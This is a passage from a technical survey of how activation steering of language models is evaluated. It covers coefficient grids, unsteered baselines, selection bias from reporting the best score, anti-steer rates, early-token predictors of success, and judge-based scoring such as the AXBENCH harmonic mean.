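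The two studies summarize results across the coefficient range differently. Fan and colleagues' success rates appear to average over every strength, including those that have no effect or ruin the text, while Bas and Novak's claim is about the peak. A concept that responds well only within a narrow range of coefficients has a high peak and a low average. The choice of summary also seems to matter within Bas and Novak's study. Persona archetypes peaked higher than personality traits, but in the comparison of average scores they reached only 67.1 out of 100, compared with 90.8 for personality traits.

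The formatting concepts also differ. At least 13 of the 50 low-level concepts in ASTEER require an exact count, such as "exactly 3 bullet points", or dictate how the answer opens or ends. Adding the same vector at every token is unlikely to work well for a feature that should appear once, in one place. Bas and Novak's cues include em dashes and double spacing, which can appear anywhere, but their results were still mixed. Steering worked for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting, and they conclude that it is ineffective for precise formatting. Their results for individual behaviours are therefore closer to Fan and colleagues' than the peak scores suggest.

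SteerEval helps separate surface form from exactness because it varies them independently. Xu and colleagues cover three domains (language features, sentiment and personality) at three levels of specification, with eight concepts for each combination and 72 in total. One broad personality target is autonomy. The intermediate version is to express autonomy through self-directed choice, and the exact version is to use the word "self-authored". A language model generated the concepts and test questions, rewrote the questions to avoid hinting at the target, and wrote matched answers with as few differences as possible. Human annotators then checked the data.

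The table gives the concept scores for Gemma-2-9B, out of 4, averaged over the three domains. RePS trains a steering vector on the answer pairs instead of subtracting their mean activations.

| Method | Broad | Intermediate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.66 | 3.00 | 2.76 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.02 | 2.90 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.10 | 2.91 | 2.02 |

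Difference-in-means collapses on exact concepts in all three domains, so surface form can't be the cause. At the broad level, its scores for language features (3.12) and personality (3.16) are nearly the same. Averaging over unsuitable strengths does not explain the collapse either, because Xu and colleagues chose the strength on separate validation questions. Exactness is therefore a better explanation than surface form for the low success rates in ASTEER. This could be tested with Fan and colleagues' data by comparing the best success rate for concepts that can appear anywhere, such as emojis, with the best rate for concepts tied to a count or position.

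The RePS scores also show that some vectors can steer Gemma toward exact concepts, which means difference-in-means causes much of the failure. RePS has a smaller advantage in other models, averaging 1.17 on exact concepts for Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.02 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Labels such as "abstract" and "low-level" can mean different things in different studies. Fan and colleagues place personas at their highest level of abstraction, whereas Bas and Novak place them second from the bottom. A claim that abstract concepts are easier to steer should therefore come with a list of the concepts tested.

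### Concepts that appear without steering

A model may already express a concept on many prompts, which inflates the steered score. Suppose a model writes formally on 30 of 50 prompts without steering and on 45 with it, and mentions physics on none of them without steering and on 30 with it. The steered success rate is higher for formality (90%) than for physics (60%), but steering raises formality by only 30 percentage points and physics by 60.

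Fan and colleagues handle this by excluding every prompt-concept pair that succeeds without steering. In the example, if the 30 answers that were already formal stay formal, steering changes 15 of the other 20, so the success rate for formality is 75%. Formality still ranks above physics, although steering changed twice as many answers for physics. With these pairs excluded, every counted success is a change, but each model is left with a different set of prompts. For a model that usually writes formally, the remaining prompts may be those where a formal tone is hardest to produce. Reporting the unsteered rate next to the steered one lets readers make any of these comparisons.

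In SteerEval, subtracting the unsteered baseline changes how concept types compare. Steering Gemma-2-9B with difference-in-means gave almost equal scores for broad personality concepts and broad language features. The unsteered scores were 0.45 and 1.16, so steering raised the personality score by 2.71 and the language score by 1.96.

The unsteered model's behaviour may also affect Bas and Novak's main conclusion. In their tests, steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) and misalignment behaviours (71.3 to 69.4), but much lower on public figures (51.4 to 89.1). They conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a person. This is plausible, but chat models tend to be agreeable and conscientious without steering, and they rarely imitate a public figure such as Marie Curie. Because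 Bas and Novak compare steering with prompting rather than with the unsteered model, some of the difference between categories may have existed before steering.

### Can activations predict which concepts will steer?

Testing a concept requires generating and scoring many answers, so a predictor of success that takes less computation would be useful. One candidate is separation, or how far apart the activations of the positive and negative examples are. Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and average trait score across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports r = 0.76 across 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for Bas and Novak's correlation is about −0.32 to 0.24.

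The two studies measure separation differently. The predictor with r = 0.76 is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖²/(Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here μ is the difference between the mean activations, and Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the variances of the positive and negative examples, summed over all coordinates. Bas and Novak define separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, and divide neither by the spread of the examples.

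Without that correction, noise makes the examples look better separated. If an experimenter estimates μ from n independent texts of each kind, the expected squared length of the estimate is

‖μ‖² + (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)/n

Suppose the true distance is 4 and each variance is 200. With 10 texts of each kind, the expected squared length is 16 + 40 = 56, or a distance of about 7.5. With 100 texts of each kind, it is 16 + 4 = 20, or a distance of about 4.5. A noisy behaviour can therefore appear well separated even though its estimated direction is poor. Bas and Novak's data fit this account, since the measured difference shrank but steering improved as they added examples.

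The studies also measure success differently. *Signatures* measures the difference between the logits of the desired and undesired answers, and defines steerability as the slope of that difference as the coefficient increases. By the first-order formula Δs ≈ c·vᵀ∇s, a longer v gives a steeper slope. If the vectors keep their original length, as the definitions suggest, a longer μ raises both the predictor and the outcome, so part of their correlation comes from length alone. In free text, a longer vector makes the output break down at a smaller coefficient, so greater length could lower Bas and Novak's average if it covers a fixed range of coefficients.

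Vector length probably does not explain the whole correlation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* also tests the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each example pair. This measure does not change if all activations are scaled up, yet it correlates with steerability almost as strongly as the signal-to-noise ratio does (0.63 to 0.82 in the individual models, against 0.69 to 0.82 for the ratio). The ratio's correlation pooled over all six models is still 0.74 after controlling for layer. The evidence supports the ratio as a predictor for multiple-choice questions. It is still unclear whether the ratio works for free text, which could be tested directly on Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours.

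### Why screening concepts biases the score

Using a good predictor to drop unpromising concepts before measuring controllability raises the score without any change in the model. If the predictor and steerability follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.76, the quarter of concepts with the highest predicted values averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on the predictor. The expected steerability of these concepts is therefore 0.76 × 1.27 ≈ 0.97 standard deviations above the mean.

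Selecting concepts by how well they are predicted to steer distorts comparisons between models even more. Suppose model A responds to steering on 80 of 100 concepts and model B on 30. An experimenter who could perfectly predict which concepts respond, and kept the 25 best for each model, would give both a score of 100%. Using model A's activations to choose one list for both models would instead favour A.

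The predictor is more useful for improving the example texts. In a simulation where the true direction was known, *Signatures* found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the signal-to-noise ratio and how well the estimated direction matched the true one. Low separation may therefore mean that the estimated direction is poor and that better examples could improve it. The researcher can rewrite the texts and keep the concept in the list, whatever the result.

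Informal judgement can bias a list in the same way. Researchers who choose Paris or anger because earlier papers steered toward them already expect steering to work. Such concepts are useful as positive controls, but their pass rate doesn't estimate how the model responds to concepts in general. Fan and colleagues kept concepts that seemed nearly impossible, including "exactly 3 bullet points", because they wanted to predict failures as well as successes. Their success rates would probably have been higher with a list of familiar concepts.

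### How many concepts are enough?

In the audit of 17 models by Wu, Zhao and Chen, 19 of 24 concepts passed for Qwen3-4B, a pass-rate of 0.79. The Wilson formula, which works better than the usual approximation in small samples, gives the uncertainty from the choice of concepts:

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n)

With 19 of 24 concepts passing, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 0.60 to 0.91. At the same pass rate, the interval would be 0.66 to 0.88 with 50 concepts, 0.72 to 0.85 with 150, and 0.75 to 0.82 with 500.

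Testing two models on the same concepts makes the comparison more precise, because only concepts that pass in one model and fail in the other count as evidence of a difference. If five concepts pass only in model A and none only in model B, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.063. With six, p is about 0.031. So even if the same model passes every concept on which the two differ, they must differ on at least six of the 24 concepts to reach the usual 5% threshold.

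Adding prompts is a poor substitute for adding concepts. If the true success rates of concepts have variance σ_c², individual answers have variance σ_w² around their concept's rate, and each of n concepts has m prompts, then the variance of the average score is approximately

σ_c²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

More prompts reduce only the second term. With σ_c = 0.20, σ_w = 0.35, 24 concepts and 6 prompts, the standard error is about 0.050. For the same total number of answers, increasing the prompts to 60 reduces it to 0.042, while increasing the concepts to 240 reduces it to 0.016. The 1.42 million answers in ASTEER therefore give precise results for its 150 concepts, but only 150 observations of how concepts differ.

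Overlap reduces the effective number further. ASTEER includes both a teacher and a tutor persona, and both three and five bullet points. In SteerEval, the three levels elaborate the same core targets, so the 72 concepts seem to come from 24 families. If concepts come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 24 concepts form 12 pairs with a within-pair correlation of ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to 16 independent concepts. This widens the interval around a pass-rate of 0.79 to 0.55–0.92. The matched pairs in the audit, such as Paris and Tokyo, may have a similar effect, because each concept's test also uses its partner's direction.

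All these intervals treat the concepts as random draws from a larger population. That is reasonable for AXBENCH, where the population is the set of labelled features. For a list that researchers or a language model wrote, the interval covers only how much the score might change with another list written the same way, not with a list from a different source.

### Success that any disturbance could produce

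A high success rate on a large, varied list still does not show that the concept directions caused the success, because strong steering can damage text in ways that resemble some concepts. Bas and Novak found that steering raised hallucination scores more than 60 points above prompting, and they infer that hallucination has a distinct representation that is easy to amplify. However, across all behaviours, steered outputs averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted outputs. A disrupted model may produce false statements whichever direction it is steered in. Testing this requires steering along random directions of similar strength, even with 1,000 evaluation prompts per behaviour.

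The same concern applies to redundancy, one of Xu and colleagues' language features, because over-steered text often repeats itself. The concern is weaker for a target such as a valid JSON object, which a random disturbance is unlikely to produce. A survey is more informative if it includes several such targets, but it still needs control directions.

Low scores are also ambiguous when a survey uses only one steering method, because they could mean that the model can't express the concept or that no steering vector can produce it. In SteerEval, difference-in-means scored near zero on exact concepts with Gemma-2-9B. Prompting scored 2.76, so the model can express them, and RePS scored 2.02, which is strong evidence that a steering vector can produce them.

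## Choosing the coefficients and the point at which to report

Whether a model appears steerable also depends on which coefficients are tried. If they are all too weak, the concept never appears, and if they are all too strong, the answers become incoherent. Most studies therefore try a grid of coefficients and summarize the results as one number, such as the best score or the average. The choice of grid and the choice of summary can each change the result for the same model.

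### The usual dose-response curve

Fan and colleagues had a judge model classify every answer in ASTEER as under-steered, successful or over-steered. As the coefficient grew, under-steering became steadily less common and over-steering steadily more common, in all three models and with both kinds of direction. The success rate rose and then fell.

If u(c) and o(c) are the shares of under-steered and over-steered answers, the success rate is

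s(c) = 1 − u(c) − o(c)

Success peaks at the coefficient where over-steering begins to grow faster than under-steering shrinks. The peak is high only if most answers pick up the concept before many become incoherent. If 40% of answers still lack the concept at a coefficient where 30% are incoherent, only 30% succeed.

A score for the concept alone can follow a different curve. In AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction. The concept score rose and then fell when they steered at the earlier of two layers, but at the later layer it mostly kept rising. Bas and Novak also rated the trait separately from the quality of the text. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance kept falling as the coefficient increased and approached zero at the top of the range.

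The inverted U has exceptions. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five traits. Autonomy and deference followed the usual curve, with a sudden collapse at the end. Steering for eagerness to use tools degraded behaviour at intermediate coefficients, then produced a new, stable behaviour at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, stronger steering only suppressed the model's questions to the user, without producing any other behaviour in their place. An experimenter who stopped at the first sign of damage would have missed the second working range for tool use.

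### Where the grid should start and end

The published grids differ widely. Two further examples come from *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which steered four chat models toward and away from seven behaviours with CAA, and *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026), which split difference-in-means vectors into simpler components.

| Study | Coefficients tried | How the study uses them |
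|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 14 factors | Choose the best per concept on five prompts, score it on five others |
| Fan and colleagues | 45 for difference-in-means, 18 for probes | Map success over the whole range |
| Bas and Novak | 1 to 20 | Map the range, compare peaks and averages |
| Raj | Nine values from −2 to 2 | Choose the best within a capability limit, then test it on new data |
| Hiramatsu and colleagues | Weak, intermediate and strong | Set the three values once per model and layer |

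A coefficient range that suits one direction or model can be useless for another. On Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, Fan and colleagues needed coefficients about 20 times larger for probe directions than for difference-in-means directions. On Llama-3.2-3B, the coefficients for probe directions were less than a twentieth as large as on the other two models.

Vector length could explain much of these gaps, which Fan and colleagues interpret as differences in sensitivity. Suppose one model's activations are k times as long as another's. Its difference-in-means vector is then also k times as long, so the same coefficient gives an equally strong push relative to the activations. But a probe multiplies its weights by the activations, so it makes the same predictions with weights 1/k as long. To give an equally strong relative push, this shorter vector has to be scaled up to k times the length of the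 other model's push, which takes a coefficient k² times as large. By this reasoning, a 4.5-fold difference in activation length is enough to produce a 20-fold difference in probe coefficients.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* infers that coherence depends on the direction of the push as well as its size, partly because the model stayed coherent at a coefficient of 3 with the autonomy vector but not with the deference vector. However, the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so the larger push alone could explain the difference.

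*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered a Gemma and a Qwen model away from sycophancy with vectors for critical personas, and compared these with ten random vectors. The useful range of coefficients differed widely between the two models. On Gemma, the persona vectors could be told apart from the random ones by the time the coefficient reached +1000, and they worked best at +2000. On Qwen, the effect was already clear around 200, and some conditions broke down at 500. A grid chosen to suit Qwen would have ended before Gemma showed any effect.

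A short pilot for each model and type of direction avoids this problem. The experimenter lowers the smallest positive coefficient until it changes almost nothing, and raises the largest until most answers break down. If the best score still falls at either end of the grid, the grid is too short.

The best coefficient can also depend on how much data was used to build the direction. Bas and Novak built vectors for a vegan persona from different numbers of examples. Vectors from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those from more examples kept improving at higher ones. They conclude that more data permits stronger steering. However, noise makes a vector from few examples longer, so the same coefficient gives a larger push. Using the vector lengths from the earlier example of estimation noise, a coefficient of 6 on a vector built from 10 texts of each kind gives the same size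 of push as a coefficient of 10 on a vector built from 100.

### How finely to space it

Raising a coefficient from 1 to 2 doubles the steering strength, while raising it from 19 to 20 increases it by about 5%. A geometric grid makes each coefficient r times the previous one, so every step is the same proportional increase.

Suppose that steering toward a concept succeeds for coefficients from a to b, and let w = b/a be the width of this range. On a logarithmic scale, the range has length ln w, and neighbouring grid points with ratio r are ln r apart. If r ≤ w, at least one grid point falls inside the range, provided that the grid covers it. If r > w, the grid can miss the range, and a range at a random position contains a grid point with probability ln w/ln r.

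To cover coefficients whose largest value is R times the smallest, the grid needs

n = 1 + ln R/ln r

points, with the fraction rounded up. For a 20-fold span at r = 1.5, the fraction is 7.4, so the grid needs nine points. At r = 2 it needs only six, but a concept with w = 1.2 would then have a 26% chance of being caught, compared with 45% at r = 1.5. Catching every such concept takes 18 points.

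These differences matter because the range of coefficients that works varies widely. Fan and colleagues found that some concepts went from under-steering to over-steering within a small change of coefficient, while others had a broad working range. The position of the range also varied, and prompts had a smaller effect. A coarse grid therefore makes concepts with narrow ranges look unsteerable.

Evenly spaced coefficients work poorly here because the relative steps between them are largest at the low end. A grid of whole numbers from 1 to 20 doubles the coefficient in its first step, and trait expression in Bas and Novak's tests peaked toward the lower end of that range. Nine geometrically spaced points would cover the range with each coefficient at most 1.5 times the previous one, leaving 11 of the original 20 points to extend the grid below 1 or refine it around the peak.

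As the coefficient grows, under-steering becomes less common and over-steering more common, so a binary search can replace the full grid. The experimenter tests the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, goes higher if most answers lack the concept or lower if most are incoherent, and repeats. Each step halves the remaining range, so about five steps can replace the 18 points needed for w = 1.2. The search fails for a trait with two working ranges, and with few prompts a noisy result can send it in the wrong direction.

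### Zero and negative coefficients

A coefficient of zero supplies the baseline and allows for the result that steering isn't worthwhile. Raj included it when choosing the coefficient with the strongest effect that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy in general-knowledge and reasoning tests. Of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj selected zero in 32 with a limit of one percentage point, in one with a limit of three points, and in none with a limit of five. Without zero in the grid, no coefficient would have met the one-point limit in those 32 cases, and an average over the other 24 would describe only the cases in which steering was possible within that limit.

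Negative coefficients test whether reversing the direction reverses the effect. If v represents a concept, adding it should strengthen the concept and subtracting it should weaken it. Raj checked this in free text, where a judge scored the target behaviour from 0 to 4. The average score for sycophancy was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. The score for hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with either sign.

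A study with positive coefficients only would report that its vector increases hallucination by 0.22. Comparing both signs makes it possible to split the effect into a directional part and a part that ignores the sign:

directional = [s(c) − s(−c)]/2

sign-independent = [s(c) + s(−c)]/2 − s(0)

These are +0.71 and −0.23 for sycophancy, and about 0 and +0.22 for hallucination. General damage to the model is a plausible cause of the hallucination values, as it is for the hallucination scores of Bas and Novak. The split is approximate here because Raj chose the positive and negative coefficients separately, so they can differ in size.

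Some scores can't show a decrease because they are already at their minimum without steering. For example, if a model never mentions Paris, steering can't make it mention Paris less often. The log-probability of "Paris" can still fall, so it is a better measure for such concepts.

### Why an average depends on the ends of the grid

The average success rate over a grid falls when the experimenter adds coefficients that don't work. If steering toward a concept works only at coefficients 2, 3 and 4, its success rate is 30% on a grid of whole numbers from 1 to 10 and 15% on one from 1 to 20.

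The overall success rates of 10.7% to 23.2% in ASTEER appear to pool all strengths, as do the rates for each concept level. Fan and colleagues' discussion supports this, because they treat the overall rates as evidence that success stays low throughout the range of coefficients. The overall rate is also slightly below the plain average of the three concept levels in all six combinations of model and method. Pooling individual answers would have this effect if fewer low-level pairs had succeeded without steering, because more of them would then remain after the exclusions. If the rates do pool all strengths, they describe an answer at a typical point on the grid and do not mean that steering at its best setting fails for four out of five concepts.

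The same pooling makes comparisons between methods less reliable. On Qwen3-1.7B, difference-in-means succeeded in 18.7% of cases and probes in 10.7%, but the two methods used different coefficient grids. If the probe grid extended further into coefficients that do nothing or ruin the text, probes would have a lower success rate even if their directions were equally good.

An average over evenly spaced coefficients favours concepts that need large ones. Suppose that steering succeeds at coefficients from 1 to 2 for one concept and from 10 to 20 for another. Both tolerate a doubling of the coefficient, but a grid of whole numbers from 1 to 20 has two successful points for the first concept and 11 for the second. A geometric grid has about the same number for each.

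### The bias from reporting the best coefficient

Reporting the best score avoids this dependence, but the result then depends on how many settings were tried. Each score contains noise from the choice of prompts, the sampling of text and the judge, and the highest score tends to be one that the noise has raised. If 14 coefficients are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the highest of the 14 scores is on average 1.7 standard deviations above the true value. The figure is 2.2 for 45 coefficients and 2.4 for the 81 combinations of nine layers and nine coefficients.

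Suppose that scores on a scale from 0 to 2 have a standard deviation of 0.7 between prompts. An average over five prompts then has a standard error of 0.31, and the best of 14 such averages would overstate the true score by 0.53. This is more than twice the average score of 0.239 that difference-in-means reached in AXBENCH. The actual bias would be smaller because the coefficients are not equally good, so only those near the peak are likely to score best. Their scores are also correlated, because they use the same prompts. A correlation of ρ multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ), which reduces 0.53 to 0.38 at ρ = 0.5.

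Wu and colleagues remove this bias by splitting the instructions. For each concept and method, they generate answers to ten instructions at all 14 factors, choose the best factor on five instructions and report its score on the other five. Noise that raised a factor's score on the first five doesn't affect its score on the other five, so the reported score is a fair estimate for the chosen factor.

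It still tends to underestimate the best factor's score, because selecting on five prompts often picks the wrong factor. If two factors have true scores that differ by 0.2, with the same standard deviation as before and independent errors, selecting on five prompts picks the worse one about 33% of the time, and selecting on 50 prompts does so about 8% of the time. A method whose score peaks sharply loses more from a wrong choice than one with a broad peak, so a small selection set also affects the ranking of methods.

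The split also leaves only five test prompts per concept, so the score for a single concept is very noisy, although the noise largely averages out over 500 concepts. Both halves use the same judge and the same collection of instructions, so a factor that scores well because of a weakness in the judge does so on both. One could choose the factor on each half in turn, score it on the other half and average the two results. This would use all ten prompts for testing without generating more text.

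With larger splits, the bias can almost disappear. Raj chose the layer and coefficient on 68 to 300 validation questions per behaviour, fixed them, and tested on a similar number of new questions. Over 109 different nonzero settings, the probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones. The larger splits are probably only part of the reason. Probabilities are less noisy than a judge's ratings, and where the capability limit decided the coefficient, it was not chosen for having the highest of several noisy scores.

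Control directions need the same search, since the best of 14 scores for a random direction is biased upward as well.

### One coefficient per concept, one per model, or the whole curve

Suppose that a model has the following true success rates for three concepts:

| Concept | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 4 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 10% | 40% | 80% |

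With the best coefficient for each concept, the average success rate is 87%. With the same coefficient for all three concepts, the highest average is 53%, at c = 4. The average over the whole grid is 41%, and adding c = 16 to the grid, with a success rate of zero for every concept, lowers it to 33%.

The first figure is relevant to a user who can tune the coefficient for each concept, and the second to a user who needs a default that works without tuning. The second penalizes a model whose concepts need different coefficients. Hiramatsu and colleagues use a default when they interpret unlabelled components of a steering vector. They scale every component to the same multiple of the average activation length, because they don't yet know which concept to tune each one for.

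The data used to choose the coefficient should match the purpose. Wu and colleagues chose it on other prompts for the same concept, which suits a coefficient tuned for each concept. In the audit of 17 models, Wu, Zhao and Chen chose it on other concepts, which tests how well a default coefficient works for a concept it wasn't tuned on.

The slope of the score is one way to summarize the whole curve without choosing a coefficient. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* defines steerability in this way. The usual estimate is the least-squares slope

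S = Σ(c − c̄)(s(c) − s̄)/Σ(c − c̄)²

where the sums run over the grid and c̄ and s̄ are the averages of the coefficients and scores. It uses every measurement, so it doesn't reward one lucky score. But it describes the curve well only where the response is close to a straight line.

Suppose a score rises by 1 for each unit of c up to c = 4 and then stays level. On whole-number coefficients from 0 to 4 the slope is 1, while on a grid from 0 to 8 it is 0.5. If the score instead falls back to zero between 4 and 8, the slope is 0, even though steering works well at 4. Bas and Novak report negative slopes for most of their personas. Trait expression rose at first, so the slopes are negative because the grid ran far past the peak, not because the vectors pointed the wrong way.

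A ceiling also distorts comparisons between two slopes. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compares steering in chat with steering in agents, where the model acts on a task. The curves were not linear, so the paper rejects the ratio of slopes and measures how far one curve is shifted along the coefficient axis. Suppose that the effect in chat is c/(1 + c) and that an agent always needs twice the coefficient for the same effect. Although this factor of two is constant, the agent's effect rises from about half the chat effect at very small c to 92% of it at c = 10.

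The width of the successful range, w = b/a, is another useful summary. Multiplying v by a constant changes a and b by the same factor and leaves w unchanged, so models can be compared without first choosing a unit for the coefficient. A wide range also lets a user choose the coefficient less precisely. A report should give the width together with the height of the peak, because a model can have a wide range of coefficients at which few answers succeed.

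### Inputs pushed the wrong way

An average effect can hide inputs on which steering backfires. Suppose steering raises the score by 1.0 on 60 of 100 inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 40. The average gain is 0.4, the same as if every input had gained 0.4. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied CAA on 36 sets of two-option questions and found that its effect varied between inputs and was unreliable for many behaviours. Braun therefore measures reliability separately from effect size.

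The anti-steer rate is the share of inputs that steering pushes away from the target:

anti-steer rate = share of inputs i with s_i(c) − s_i(0) < 0

The rate in the example is 40%. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) averages such a rate over ten coefficients from 0.25 to 5. It cites earlier work in which CAA pushed 30–50% of inputs the wrong way.

For small coefficients, the first-order formula gives a change of c·vᵀ∇s_i on input i. The sign of this change does not depend on the size of c, so a better coefficient can't correct the effect on an input that weak steering pushes the wrong way. Reversing v reverses the sign for every input, so random directions have an average anti-steer rate of 50%. A direction with a rate close to 50% therefore pushes inputs the right way little more often than chance, even if its average effect is positive because the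 successful pushes are larger.

Measuring how steering changes an input's score requires the baseline s_i(0). Azizi and colleagues describe their measure as a shift, but define it as the probability of a target token minus that of an opposing token under steering, without subtracting the baseline. Taken literally, this definition counts an input as anti-steered whenever the opposing token is still more probable, even if steering has narrowed the gap. The fraction of anti-steered inputs also treats small and large changes in the wrong direction alike, so the distribution of changes is more informative than that fraction alone.

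### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Large grids take a lot of compute because the model must generate complete answers for each coefficient and a judge must score them. Fan and colleagues tested whether the outcome can be predicted from the beginning of an answer. Their predictor, SteerBoost, generates up to six tokens with steering and then runs the same tokens through the model without it. It compares the two sets of activations at several layers, measuring, for example, how far apart they are and whether their difference points along v. An ensemble of small decision trees then predicts under-steering, success or over-steering.

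The predictor was trained on 120 concepts, then tested on new prompts for those concepts and on 30 new concepts. It was scored by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three outcomes so that a common outcome can't dominate. For difference-in-means, macro-F1 was about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.69 to 0.72 on new ones. For probes, it was 0.68 to 0.74 on familiar concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on new ones. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the information that the predictor used for difference-in-means.

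SteerBoost correctly classified 87–93% of over-steered answers, but misclassified 20–37% of successful ones as under-steered. It is therefore well suited to finding the upper end of a grid with little compute. It is less suited to replacing the judge, because counting its predictions in place of judged answers could make a model look more or less steerable than it is.

Fan and colleagues also used SteerBoost to search for a coefficient for each prompt. The search ranks all the coefficients by their predicted chance of success, generates full answers for up to 20 of them in that order, and stops at the first success. For difference-in-means, it found a successful answer about 98% as often as an exhaustive search and generated about 11% as many tokens. Trying coefficients in ascending order until one succeeded took about 2.5 times as many tokens as SteerBoost.

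This method is a good way to obtain a steered answer, but its success rate is a poor measure of controllability. It counts a prompt as solved if the judge accepts any answer, so it has the same bias as reporting the best score. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed answers and its errors are independent. A prompt on which all 20 full answers fail would still have a 33% chance of counting as solved, and an exhaustive search over 45 coefficients would raise this to 60%. Errors on similar answers are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. Even so, a fair measurement would generate and judge a new answer at the chosen coefficient.

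Fan and colleagues' approach also takes a lot of computation before it saves any. Generating the labelled data took about a day and a half on 15 graphics processors for each combination of model and method, and they tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters. For a single comparison of two models, a pilot followed by a nine-point grid is likely to take less computation.

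## Scoring the steered output

Researchers score steered output in four main ways, and the same vector can pass one test and fail another. The methods differ in whether the model writes any text and in who or what evaluates the output.

| Readout | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Small shifts toward or away from chosen words | Whether the model uses those words, or writes coherently |
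| Forced choice | Which of the listed answers steering favours | Whether the model follows an answer's meaning or its letter; how it behaves in free text |
| Automatic judge | The concept, relevance and fluency of thousands of full answers | Anything that the judge misreads |
| Human raters | What readers notice in the text | Results for a large grid, or fine distinctions on which raters disagree |

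Token probabilities take little compute to measure and are sensitive to small effects, but they may change a lot without changing the text. If steering raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, its log-probability rises by 6.9, yet the model still almost never writes the word. Forced choice compares the probabilities of answers written by the experimenter, so its score doesn't show whether steering has broken the model's own text, which only judges and human raters read.

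### The AXBENCH score

In AXBENCH, a judge model gives each answer a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

An answer with ratings of (2, 1, 1) scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. An answer with ratings of (2, 2, 0) expresses the concept and follows the instruction but isn't fluent, so it scores 0. An ordinary average would give both answers 1.33.

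The score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so every answer without a zero rating scores at least 1. AXBENCH reports an average of 0.239 for difference-in-means, so at least 76% of the answers had a zero on one or more ratings.

The harmonic mean should be computed for each answer before averaging. Two answers rated (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) both score 0. Averaging their ratings first gives (1, 2, 1) and a score of 1.2, although neither answer is both fluent and on concept.

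The overall score can also rise when steering makes an answer less relevant and less fluent. A good answer that doesn't mention the concept has ratings of (0, 2, 2) and scores 0. If steering changes the ratings to (1, 1, 1), the score rises to 1 even though the relevance and fluency ratings have halved. Reporting the three ratings separately shows this loss.

### When the concept score rises and the text falls apart

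In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a separate input channel for steering and compared it with ordinary models steered by existing methods. They used 100 AXBENCH concepts, ten instructions per concept and 12 strengths, and rated the outputs on the same three scales. The table shows their results for difference-in-means at seven of the strengths. "Quality" is the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency ratings.

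| Strength | Pythia-2.8B: concept | quality | Qwen2.5-3B: concept | quality | SmolLM3-3B: concept | quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
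| 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

On Pythia, raising the steering strength from 0.2 to 4 more than doubles the concept score, from 0.50 to 1.09, but lowers quality from 1.01 to 0.04. At that quality, at most 4% of the answers can have scored above zero on both instruction and fluency. Castillo and colleagues explain that the judge finds concept-related content in text that is no longer coherent.

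Choosing a method by its concept score alone would pick the wrong one. On Pythia, the concept score peaks at 1.11 for difference-in-means, 0.89 for LoRA fine-tuning and 0.45 for prompting. At those peaks, the quality score is 0.03 for difference-in-means, 1.38 for LoRA and 1.39 for prompting.

A low concept score is also ambiguous, because an unsteered model and one that steering has ruined can score about the same. SmolLM3's concept score is 0.29 without steering and 0.27 at a strength of 6, but its quality drops from 1.71 to 0.01.

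### Scoring with the probe that supplied the direction

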